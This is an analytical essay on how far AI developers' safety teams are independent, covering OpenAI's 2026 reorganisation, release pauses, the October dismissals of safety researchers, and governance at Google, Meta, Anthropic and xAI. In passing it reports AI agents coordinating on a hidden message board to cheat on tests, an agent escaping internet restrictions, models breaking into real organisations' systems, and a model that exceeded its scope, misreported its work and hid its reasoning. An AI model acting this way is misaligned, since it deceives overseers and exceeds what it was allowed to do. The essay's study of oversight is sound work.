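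The final judgement is easier to separate. In machine learning, if a model trains on the test problems, or developers keep adjusting it until it passes them, a good score no longer shows that it can handle new problems. Researchers therefore keep some problems back until the end. A safety test loses value in the same way once developers have used it to correct the model.

OpenAI was right to turn the long-running model's failures into new tests and to use them to improve the model. But passing those tests later would be weak evidence of safety, because the company had used the same failures to improve the model. Someone who had not worked on the fixes could write new tests, keep them from the developers, and run them just before release.

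The same approach would work inside OpenAI. Alignment researchers and people who build safeguards could stay with the model developers, where Chen wants them. A smaller group could hold back some of the tests, write its own verdict on the remaining risk and report to somebody other than the head of research. It would need free access to the first group's work, and the two groups would have to exchange staff occasionally so that the smaller one kept up with the technology. OpenAI would have to duplicate some work. Chen's argument for early influence would still hold, because it concerns how to make models safe and doesn't justify giving the same executive control of the verdict.

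Preparedness was the natural place for such a group. OpenAI describes splitting the team's work among leaders who report through Jain to Glaese, which is a step away from creating one.

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026, and who decided

The strongest evidence in favor of the new structure is that OpenAI stopped or restricted work several times in the months that followed. A research division determined to silence its safety staff would have been unlikely to do that. But the public record rarely shows who made these decisions, and OpenAI was under heavy outside pressure when it made most of them.

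| Decision in 2026 | Who is known to have made it | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in internal access to the long-running model, disclosed 20 July | Nobody named | None known to be specific to it |
| Pauses in reinforcement learning, August | Nobody named; Glaese explained the new requirements | Scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident |
| Restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, August and September | Nobody named | The same scrutiny, and the company's published rules |
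| Pause in training the most capable models, September | Nobody named | New incidents involving AI agents |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Nobody named; Jain explained the reasons | A state lawsuit, a Senate hearing and the training pause |

In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results so that it produces more of them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company paused this training for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* reported that the company froze or slowed some research after the Hugging Face incident. These pauses delayed OpenAI's work in a competitive market, but they followed a public failure so serious that almost any management would have stopped to repair its systems, whatever its safety team advised.

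Outsiders can learn a little more from the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI had written rules for the case. In August it moved parts of the model's testing into more isolated environments. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. The short interval suggests that the company had its safeguards ready before it announced the finding. This is consistent with its rules, but the finding did not visibly delay the release, and outsiders cannot tell whether an adviser had wanted to wait longer.

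Later in September, OpenAI paused training again after an AI agent got round internet restrictions during a training task and reached a public chatbot. By December, the company was presenting the pause as a choice it had made for safety, even though it weakened its competitive position and the company did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) set that account beside TechCrunch's, which linked the pause to a series of safety incidents. Both accounts can be true, because a company may lose ground to competitors through a pause it could hardly have avoided.

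The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of the safety team's influence. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, inside ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, but abandoned the launch after researchers reported problems in testing. Jain told The Wall Street Journal that the model was less likely than its predecessor to give up on hard tasks, but fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in telling users clearly what it had done, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations.

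The timing was bad for OpenAI's business. The news came a day before its annual developer conference, and its rival Anthropic launched a new model the same day. The faults Jain described also seem to lie outside the three areas that the *Preparedness Framework* covers. If so, OpenAI held back the model even though its best-known safety rules did not require it to. That speaks well of the people involved, but it also means that no published threshold would require OpenAI to do the same next time.

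OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of its safety team's power than it first appears. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week. OpenAI also planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, so it gave up a launch date without writing off the investment. Customers do not want an agent that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work, so the product staff may have been as unhappy with the model as the safety staff. The decision would be stronger evidence of the safety team's power if the fault had been one that customers didn't mind, such as unusual skill at designing weapons.

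OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, the week Heidecke announced his departure, although by its own account the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with previous models, as Zeff reported for Wired. In September, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a similar reason. Astra may have been much worse than GPT-5.6. If it wasn't, something made OpenAI stricter between the two decisions, possibly the reorganisation, or the Hugging Face incident and the pressure that followed it. These came within weeks of each other, so the public record isn't enough to separate their effects.

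### The five tests before and after July 2026

The safety teams' position on appointment and removal has weakened. Altman oversaw them directly until he gave up that role in 2026, and he could at least weigh a safety leader's objections against those of a research leader of equal rank. Since July, one research executive has announced the changes to safety leadership, and the head of safety systems has reported to another. Jain began as interim head while the company looked for a permanent one. An interim head who wants the permanent post has a reason to please the people who will choose who gets it. By late September the press was describing her as head of safety systems, without the word "interim". If OpenAI had made her appointment permanent, she would no longer have that reason.

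Very little is public about the teams' pay and budgets before or after the change. ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI's planned share sale could value the company at up to $1 trillion. If safety staff own shares, a warning that delays a major product could cost them money, whether they report to Altman or to Glaese. The disputed promise to Superalignment is still the most concrete budget figure available for any of these teams.

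OpenAI's safety teams can probably see more of what its models do than they once could. Before the reorganisation, staff failed to notice for weeks that AI agents were using a secret message board to discuss how to cheat on tests. The agents used it throughout May and June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That failure is evidence that the old arrangement did not work well. OpenAI said in November that it now monitored its frontier models across most uses inside and outside the company, including every internal use that involved tools. Asianet Newsable reported that the new software should flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes. These claims come from the company, and the improvement probably owes more to the incident than to the reorganisation, since it could have happened under any reporting line.

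OpenAI's practice of halting work has changed more than its rules on who can halt it. It halted work more often and more visibly after July than before. OpenAI's November post says that developers must show stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, in addition to the safety reviews between stages. It also describes new "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These changes could give safety staff more chances to object. However, the post does not say who can refuse permission, or what happens if Jain and Glaese disagree, so outsiders can see that OpenAI is willing to stop but can't tell whether its safety team can force it to.

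The evidence is mixed on whom the safety team can tell about its concerns. Jain described GPT-6.1 Astra's failures to a newspaper while she was still in her job, which gave the public more detail than a bare announcement would have. But the company had already decided to shelve the model, so her account was in line with its interests. Robinson published his criticism of the launch culture as he left. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI dismissed the three in October, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, while they believed the reason was their safety advocacy. Outsiders still lack an example of a serving member of the safety team publicly disagreeing with a release that the company went ahead with.

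## What has happened to safety teams at other developers?

Before OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in 2024, other large developers had broken up teams that studied the harms of their AI. Google parted with the two leaders of such a team in 2020 and 2021, and Microsoft and Meta each disbanded one in 2023. At Anthropic, the important change was to the rules. In February 2026, the company loosened its promise to stop when its safeguards fall short. xAI has disclosed so little about its safety staff that outsiders can hardly judge them.

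### Google and Microsoft

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied how AI systems could harm people, for example by reproducing prejudices in their training data. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She said she would arrange to leave unless they told her who had reviewed it, and in December Google ended her employment immediately. Google says she resigned, while Gebru says Google fired her.

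Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its security rules by moving confidential documents out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her own email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research at the time, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant work. He may have been right. But Google's management was building products on the technology the paper criticised and also decided whether the paper could be published, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the objection was scientific or commercial. The paper came out in March 2021 anyway, because some of its authors worked at a university and didn't need Google's permission. Co-authors outside the company did more to get the findings published than any protection Google gave its own researchers.

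At Microsoft, the ethics and society team helped product staff apply the company's written AI principles. Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven after a reorganisation in October 2022, and that Microsoft then cut the rest as part of 10,000 company-wide job cuts. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules. The published principles would not have shown that Microsoft had lost people whose job was to turn them into product designs.

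Google merged its main AI research groups into Google DeepMind in 2023, which has since relied on councils of senior staff for safety decisions. It described two of them in April 2025. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against the company's AI principles. Its chairs at the time were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led work on responsibility. The AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of very capable AI and recommends precautions.

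A council like this is harder to abolish than a team of seven, and its members are senior enough to be heard by the chief executive. However, some of them also help run the company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives, and recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit.

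### Meta's two attempts

Meta set up its Responsible AI team in 2019. According to The Information, it split up the team in November 2023 and sent most of its members to the group that built generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI and that the people who moved would continue to support that work. The case for this change resembles Mark Chen's case for the OpenAI reorganisation of 2026 and has the same weakness, because most of these people now answered to managers who wanted to ship products.

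In June 2026, Meta hired three founders of Virtue AI, a security start-up, and other members of their team to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, its main AI division, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Virtue AI sold software that attacks a customer's AI system to find its weak points, and software that blocks harmful behaviour while the system is running.

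Meta divided the founders between two reporting lines. Bo Li and Dawn Song were to report to Nat Friedman, whom Meta had put in charge of the division's products and applied research in 2025. Sanmi Koyejo was to report to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab. None of the three answered directly to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, or to the board. Song's title was vice president of AI research, and in an interview she described "economically valuable" AI agents as the next frontier (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*). So the group seems to have worked mostly on making products secure, which is first-line work, and Meta probably did not intend it to check whether a model was safe to release.

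The arrangement ended on or before 2 October, about 14 weeks after Axios reported it, though press accounts usually round this up to four months. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes Meta spokesperson Andy Stone as saying that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". He blamed clashing work styles and said that the division remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. People Matters repeated Meta's explanation without a reply from any of the founders, so only Meta's account is public.

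A disagreement about the dangers of AI is another possible explanation. South Korea's SBS News reported in *AI 안전 강화한다더니…메타, 영입 3개월 만에 전문가들 해고* that Song had recently signed a paper with research executives at leading AI companies and prominent academics. Its signatories warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could lead to human extinction. Zuckerberg had publicly opposed a coordinated slowdown. SBS News did not claim that Meta let Song go because of the paper, and a failed hiring deal would explain the dismissal of the whole group at least as well as a disagreement with one professor would. The terms of the deal might have shown the reason, but neither company disclosed them.

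### Zuckerberg's delay of Muse

In a post on 15 September, Zuckerberg argued that competition and legal liability already push every AI developer to train its models safely. His example was Meta's decision to delay Muse. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes Muse as a model and reports a delay of several months for extra safety testing and security reviews. A Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline calls Muse an agent, so it isn't entirely clear which product he meant.

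A delay of several months is expensive, so if Meta's safety staff had asked for this one, it would be good evidence that the company listens to them. But Zuckerberg did not name anyone who had objected, and he gave this account of the delay while arguing against a joint slowdown. Outsiders could check his explanation if Meta published the test results that prompted the delay, with dates.

If his argument about liability is right, the reporting line matters much less, because a chief executive who expected to pay for every harm would want an honest safety team and would have no reason to silence it. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes their files, but much less so when the victims are strangers who cannot prove which model an attacker used, or when the damage is larger than the company could pay. Lawsuits are also slow. MyJoyOnline notes that Zuckerberg's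 post came weeks after Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The sum is large enough to get any executive's attention, but the settlement came long after children had started using the products.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. When Anthropic issued version 2 of the policy in October 2024, it gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He took over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder.

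Under version 2, staff tested a new model and wrote a report on whether it had crossed a dangerous threshold. The report went to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the officer, who decided together whether the model had crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. The officer also received reports from employees who thought the company was breaking its policy, and had to tell the board about serious breaches.

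This gives the officer a stronger formal position than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise. If both executives have to agree, the officer effectively has a veto. The policy did not specify what would happen if they disagreed.

How much the second signature protects anyone depends on who signs. A chief science officer wants the company's research to succeed, and a co-founder usually owns a large stake in the company, so Kaplan had less reason to refuse. Mia Glaese's position at OpenAI is awkward because of the same mixture of duties. But Kaplan's rank made refusing easier, because a chief executive would find a co-founder much harder to dismiss than an employee hired from outside. Outsiders know of no occasion on which the officer refused something that Amodei wanted. The officer and Amodei may always have agreed, or they may have settled their disagreements in private.

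The board's ability to correct such a pair depends partly on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities, whatever competitors were doing. That month, Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version also introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of the company's models.

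A serious argument for the change is that a pledge to stop even if others continue makes nobody safer. If Anthropic stopped and three less careful companies carried on, dangerous models would arrive at nearly the same time, and the most cautious developer would have lost its revenue, its researchers and its influence over the rules.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because a pause by one company can prompt regulators to act or give safety staff elsewhere a precedent to cite. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Index also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their own promises to pause, some of them on similar grounds. If every developer is cautious only when the others are, each can cite the others as its reason for going ahead.

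The new rule affects the safety team's credibility mainly by changing what follows from a bad test result. Under the old rule, the team only had to show that the safeguards were inadequate to trigger a pause. Under the new one, somebody must also judge whether Anthropic is far enough ahead of its competitors. Executives have special knowledge of that, but safety researchers don't. Suppose the team finds the safeguards inadequate for ten models, and Anthropic has a significant lead for four of them. The old rule would have required ten pauses, while the new one requires at most four. An outsider who sees a release can therefore no longer infer from the policy that the safety team was satisfied.

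Publishing the team's findings in the Risk Reports could make up for some of this, and the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with arranging outside reviews of these reports. The reports would be most convincing if Anthropic published one alongside a release and stated plainly in it that the safeguards were inadequate.

Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, Anadolu Agency had reported that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic's pauses, like OpenAI's that summer, followed a public failure, so outsiders learn little from them about the officer's influence.

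Anthropic also transferred staff in August. Moving engineers from products to safety is more persuasive than announcing a new priority, because the products lose those engineers' work. Outsiders could judge the transfer only if they knew how many people moved, which teams they came from and whether they were still in safety six months later.

### xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI has a published safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". The institute's reviewers said that the framework does not name anyone with the authority to make decisions or provide for an advisory, audit or oversight body. It also does not link test results to release decisions, so if a tester reported that a model had crossed a threshold, the framework would not require any particular response.

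xAI has employed some people to work on safety. CNN reported in January 2026 that three of them had announced their departures within a few weeks, leaving a team it described as already small. It is not confirmed how many people xAI has hired since, or who they report to.

The lack of evidence of a safety team at xAI does not prove that it has none. xAI did not answer the Institute's 2026 survey, for the first time since the first edition of the Index. Its silence is some evidence that it lacks a strong safety team, because answering would have taken little effort and a company with a strong team would have wanted to say so. But xAI could also have been too busy to reply, or hostile to an organisation that had criticised it.

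### How the AI Safety Index grades governance

The Summer 2026 edition of the Index graded nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June. The Institute collected public documents and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts read the evidence in the areas they knew best and gave each company a letter grade in each of six fields, with no fixed weights for the items within a field. The Institute averaged the experts' grades for each field and kept the individual grades confidential.

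The Index gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F. The Index did not cover Microsoft.

These grades are less informative about reporting lines than their title suggests. They are based on four indicators: the company's legal structure, whether its whistleblowing policy is public, how good that policy is, and how the company treats people who speak up. None directly covers who can dismiss the head of safety. "Risk governance", which covers independent oversight and who owns each risk, counts towards the separate grade for safety frameworks, where Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The five companies rank in the same order there as on the first grade, with smaller gaps between them.

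The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true, which favours companies that publish a lot. The Institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI and chose the experts itself, although it says it selected them for their expertise and because they had no conflicts of interest. Mistral objected, in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, that the Index doesn't suit its approach of developing models that users can download and modify. The scorecard also gives OpenAI an overall C, while the accompanying text calls the same score a C+. The difference between a C and a C- therefore doesn't mean much, but the gap between Anthropic's B and xAI's F probably reflects a real difference between the companies.

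A company can gain credit just for having a safety team. Reviewers gave two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, slightly higher marks for safety frameworks because they had dedicated safety teams, even though neither had published a framework of its own.

### The companies compared

The Index also has findings on three of the five tests of independence. The table combines these findings with what is known about each company's rules.

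| Developer | What the testers can examine | Who can stop a release | Whom employees can tell | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models with refusals removed; strong tests for deception and research ability | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, deciding jointly | Published whistleblowing policy | B |
| OpenAI | Models with refusals removed; the broadest range of risks | The chief executive, who can overrule the advisers; the board can reverse him | Published whistleblowing policy | C |
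| Google DeepMind | Models with refusals removed; less detailed reports | Unclear | No full policy published | C- |
| Meta | More tests than before, but none for manipulation | Executives; the framework gives the board no stated power | No full policy published | D+ |
| xAI | Weak tests, with no data on AI research ability | Nobody named | No policy published | F |

The departures are the clearest evidence on appointment and removal. Google lost both leaders of its Ethical AI team within three months, and Meta dropped the Virtue AI group about 14 weeks after news of its hiring. In both cases, the public learned of no director or outside body whose consent management had needed. Anthropic's officer is harder to remove, mainly because the company chose a founder for the job. An ordinary employee would not have that advantage.

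No developer publishes enough about its safety staff's pay and budget for a useful comparison. Outsiders would want to know at least whether the people who approve a model receive shares or bonuses that depend on its launch.

Anthropic does best on the remaining tests, though by less than one would expect from the grades. No other developer is known to give its officer a comparable formal role in decisions, but Anthropic's officer has also been a senior research executive. The Index found that Anthropic had no independent audit of its safety evaluations. Anthropic later promised to admit embedded evaluators, which may help to fill that gap.

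### Are safety teams reorganised more often than other teams?

Technology companies reorganise often, so a list of disbanded safety teams is less damning than it looks. Google's merger of its AI labs in 2023 moved far more people than the dispute over its Ethical AI team did. The Information reported in August 2025 that Meta was planning its fourth overhaul of its AI groups in six months. Microsoft's ethics team accounted for a tiny fraction of the 10,000 jobs the company cut. Journalists report the end of a safety team because readers care about it, but they rarely report the end of an advertising software team.

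To know whether safety teams fare worse, one needs the base rate, which is how often comparable teams come to an end. Suppose that any team at a fast-growing AI company has a 25% chance of disappearing in a given year. Its chance of lasting three years is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. Of five teams that existed at the start, the company would on average lose about three, even if it treated safety teams exactly like all the others. That is as many as OpenAI dissolved between 2023 and 2026. If the ordinary rate is only 10% a year, a company would still lose three or more of five teams about one time in eight. OpenAI's record alone therefore can't show that it singled out its safety teams. (These sums treat the teams as equally old and their fates as unconnected, and neither is true of OpenAI.)

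Companies hold better data in their staff directories, which record who managed each employee and when. A researcher with access could list every team that existed on a given date and follow each one for several years. Starting from the full list would avoid the bias towards cases that reached the press. The researcher would then compare each safety team with others of similar size and age in the same company, preferably teams that also earned no revenue directly. If the other teams did earn revenue, a high rate of cuts among safety teams might only show that companies cut teams that don't earn any.

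A study of how safety teams end would have to define an ending beforehand. Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, but most of the team's members kept jobs at the company. OpenAI's Safety Systems team still exists but is now further below the chief executive in the hierarchy. The study should count both outcomes, but separately, since moving a team down the hierarchy can weaken safety work as much as dissolving the team.

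To detect whether safety teams end at twice the rate of other teams, a study would need to observe about 65 endings in all, by a standard formula for comparing survival rates. This assumes equal numbers of safety teams and other teams, and a one-in-five chance of missing a real difference of that size. The public record contains far fewer cases, so several companies would have to share their data. Outsiders could try to reconstruct teams from employees' online profiles, but they would miss many changes of manager and probably many small teams.

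Even an accurate base rate for reorganisations would not show whether companies punish safety teams for objecting, which is the most important possibility to test. A company could reorganise its safety teams no more often than its other teams and still do so whenever one of them objected to a release. It would be better to compare the six months after a team objects with periods when it has raised no objections. If team leaders lost their posts three times as often after objecting, outsiders would have good reason to suspect punishment, whatever the overall rate. That analysis requires a dated list of objections, which only the companies could supply.

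## Can a safety employee oppose the chief executive and keep the job?

Safety staff at OpenAI have criticised the company in public and kept their jobs, at least for a while. According to thezvi, Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, wrote on Twitter that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, and no mass dismissals are known to have followed.

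On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say it punished them for their safety work. Their case suggests that a safety employee runs less risk by holding an unwelcome opinion than by telling outsiders what happens inside the company, although outsiders need that information more than the opinion.

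### The dismissals of October 2026

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR when METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni also worked on that investigation. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced development so that safety work can catch up, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report carried by KJZZ.

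The three also cared about monitorability, or how easily people can tell what a model is doing and why. Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and researchers can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. The three had warned colleagues about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

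The investigation followed a September press article about one such design, a version of Astra that gained performance by making its reasoning less visible. OpenAI suspected a leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Security staff called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

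Each reports a different explanation. Korbak says the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He was given no details and nothing in writing, and he points out that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he heard that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says she had needed access to the inbox for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

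In a note that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, OpenAI's research leaders said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything the researchers had described. The company told NPR that each had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It has not said publicly which information they mishandled or who received it.

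### An appeal to the board

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking the Astra design and said they had communicated with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). If that is true, some directors and executives could say whether they had approved the contacts.

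In the letter, the dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to let in the outside assessors it had promised, keep its models monitorable, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back. OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly the next day that they agreed about assessors and monitorability but stood by the dismissals. The researchers had appealed to the Safety and Security Committee, whose directors oversee management, but the committee is not known to have replied separately from management.

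Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, also sent Altman 11 sets of questions about the dismissals on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. The answers were due by 13 November, but it is not confirmed whether OpenAI replied.

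| Subject | Broadly agreed or reported without dispute | Contested |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | OpenAI dismissed all three after an internal investigation | Whether it had good reason |
| Outside contacts | Korbak's job included talking to METR | Whether any of them shared confidential information or used channels they should have avoided |
| The Astra article | It prompted a search for a leak | Who the source was; the three deny it was them |
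| The executive's email | Wang had access to the inbox | Whether she misused it |
| Safety advocacy | All three had pressed for stronger measures, and OpenAI knew it | Whether this influenced the decision |

### Breach of confidence or retaliation?

OpenAI's dismissal of three prominent critics on the same afternoon is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. Safety researchers who talk to outsiders a lot are natural suspects in any honest search for a leak. They are often also the company's most active critics, because both activities come from the same concern. An honest investigation could therefore have led to the same three dismissals, though a company that wanted to get rid of its critics could also have used their outside contacts as an excuse.

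OpenAI would deny retaliation in either case, so its denial does not help to distinguish these possibilities. It also has ordinary reasons for withholding details, including its former employees' privacy, its trade secrets and the risk of a lawsuit. The use of disappearing messages is also ambiguous, because people who handle secrets often use them as a precaution and leakers use them to avoid being caught. The messages themselves are gone, so they can't be used to settle the dispute.

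The lack of a written explanation counts somewhat against OpenAI. Privacy and secrecy are good reasons not to tell the public what an employee did, but they hardly explain why the company would not tell the employee. Each researcher could have answered a precise accusation. But lawyers often advise employers to put as little as possible in writing, so the missing explanation does not prove bad faith.

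The best evidence would be how OpenAI treats employees who break the same rules but have not criticised it. If 30 employees had discussed their work with outside researchers on private messaging apps and OpenAI had dismissed only the three best-known critics, that would strongly suggest retaliation, even if all three had broken the rules. If it had dismissed every employee it caught, its explanation would be much more convincing. An investigator from outside management could compare the cases under a duty of confidentiality and publish the conclusion without revealing how Astra works.

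Balesni himself has allowed for an innocent explanation. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he said that part of him wished the cause was merely a badly executed investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. This seems quite plausible. The executives might have sincerely believed that the three had betrayed them, and believed it more readily because the three had caused them so much trouble. In that case, neither "retaliation" nor "breach of confidence" would describe the firings well.

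### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had dismissed a safety researcher over an alleged leak before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on the team. Both dismissals followed an internal investigation, and it was not clear at first what they had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

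Aschenbrenner later said that the brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers was harmless, and that he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. Going directly to the board is what the fifth test of independence requires. If his account is right, OpenAI's staff learned that they could be fired for doing so.

Aschenbrenner's case resembles the dismissals of October 2026. Both times, OpenAI investigated a suspected leak to outside researchers and dismissed people who worked on safety, who said the leak was a pretext. But Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which act he was dismissed for, so he could describe the document and let others judge whether it was harmless. thezvi observes that this explanation made OpenAI look worse. The company may have concluded that it was safer to explain less the next time, which would make it harder to judge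 whether later dismissals were justified.

In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, who returned within days after 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding it. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Aschenbrenner appears not to have signed. This gives executives another possible motive, but it is not evidence that they acted on it. The article also cites a Washington Post report that the later inquiry into Altman's conduct gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew. If so, an employee with damaging information about Altman would have had to share it openly, soon after nearly all their colleagues had demanded his return.

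### The price of criticism after leaving

Until May 2024, OpenAI could also discourage people from criticising it after they left. Departing employees had to sign lifelong non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements or lose their vested equity, the company shares they had already earned. For many, those shares were most of their pay. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* dates the start of the practice to 2019 or earlier. The public learned of it because Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and told a journalist at Vox. *OpenAI exodus* puts the equity he gave up at 85% of his family's net worth.

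Under these terms, some former employees may have kept quiet to protect their savings. The fact that dozens of people had left without complaint was therefore almost no evidence that they had little to complain about. Their silence also made the terms themselves hard to discover.

OpenAI cancelled the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees in May 2024, soon after they became public. In July, whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements could penalise staff who took concerns to federal regulators. They alleged that this breached the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law that protects people who report wrongdoing to the commission. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected the right to contact any government agency, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024).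 Senator Chuck Grassley's staff had asked for the agreements, but the company had not yet provided them.

OpenAI later told senators that it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless both sides had agreed not to criticise each other, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*. A mutual agreement could be a fair settlement between equals, but a company with billions of dollars could also use one to silence an employee who needs a good reference, and outsiders might not know the agreement existed.

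The change made it easier for former employees to speak, but it did little for current employees because the company could still dismiss them.

### David Robinson

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and criticized its approach to safety in an essay published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, two days after the company dismissed the three researchers. Nothing shows that their dismissal prompted him to leave. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and helped draft the *Preparedness Framework*, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wrote that OpenAI relied on releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appeared, and that advanced AI needed precautions closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

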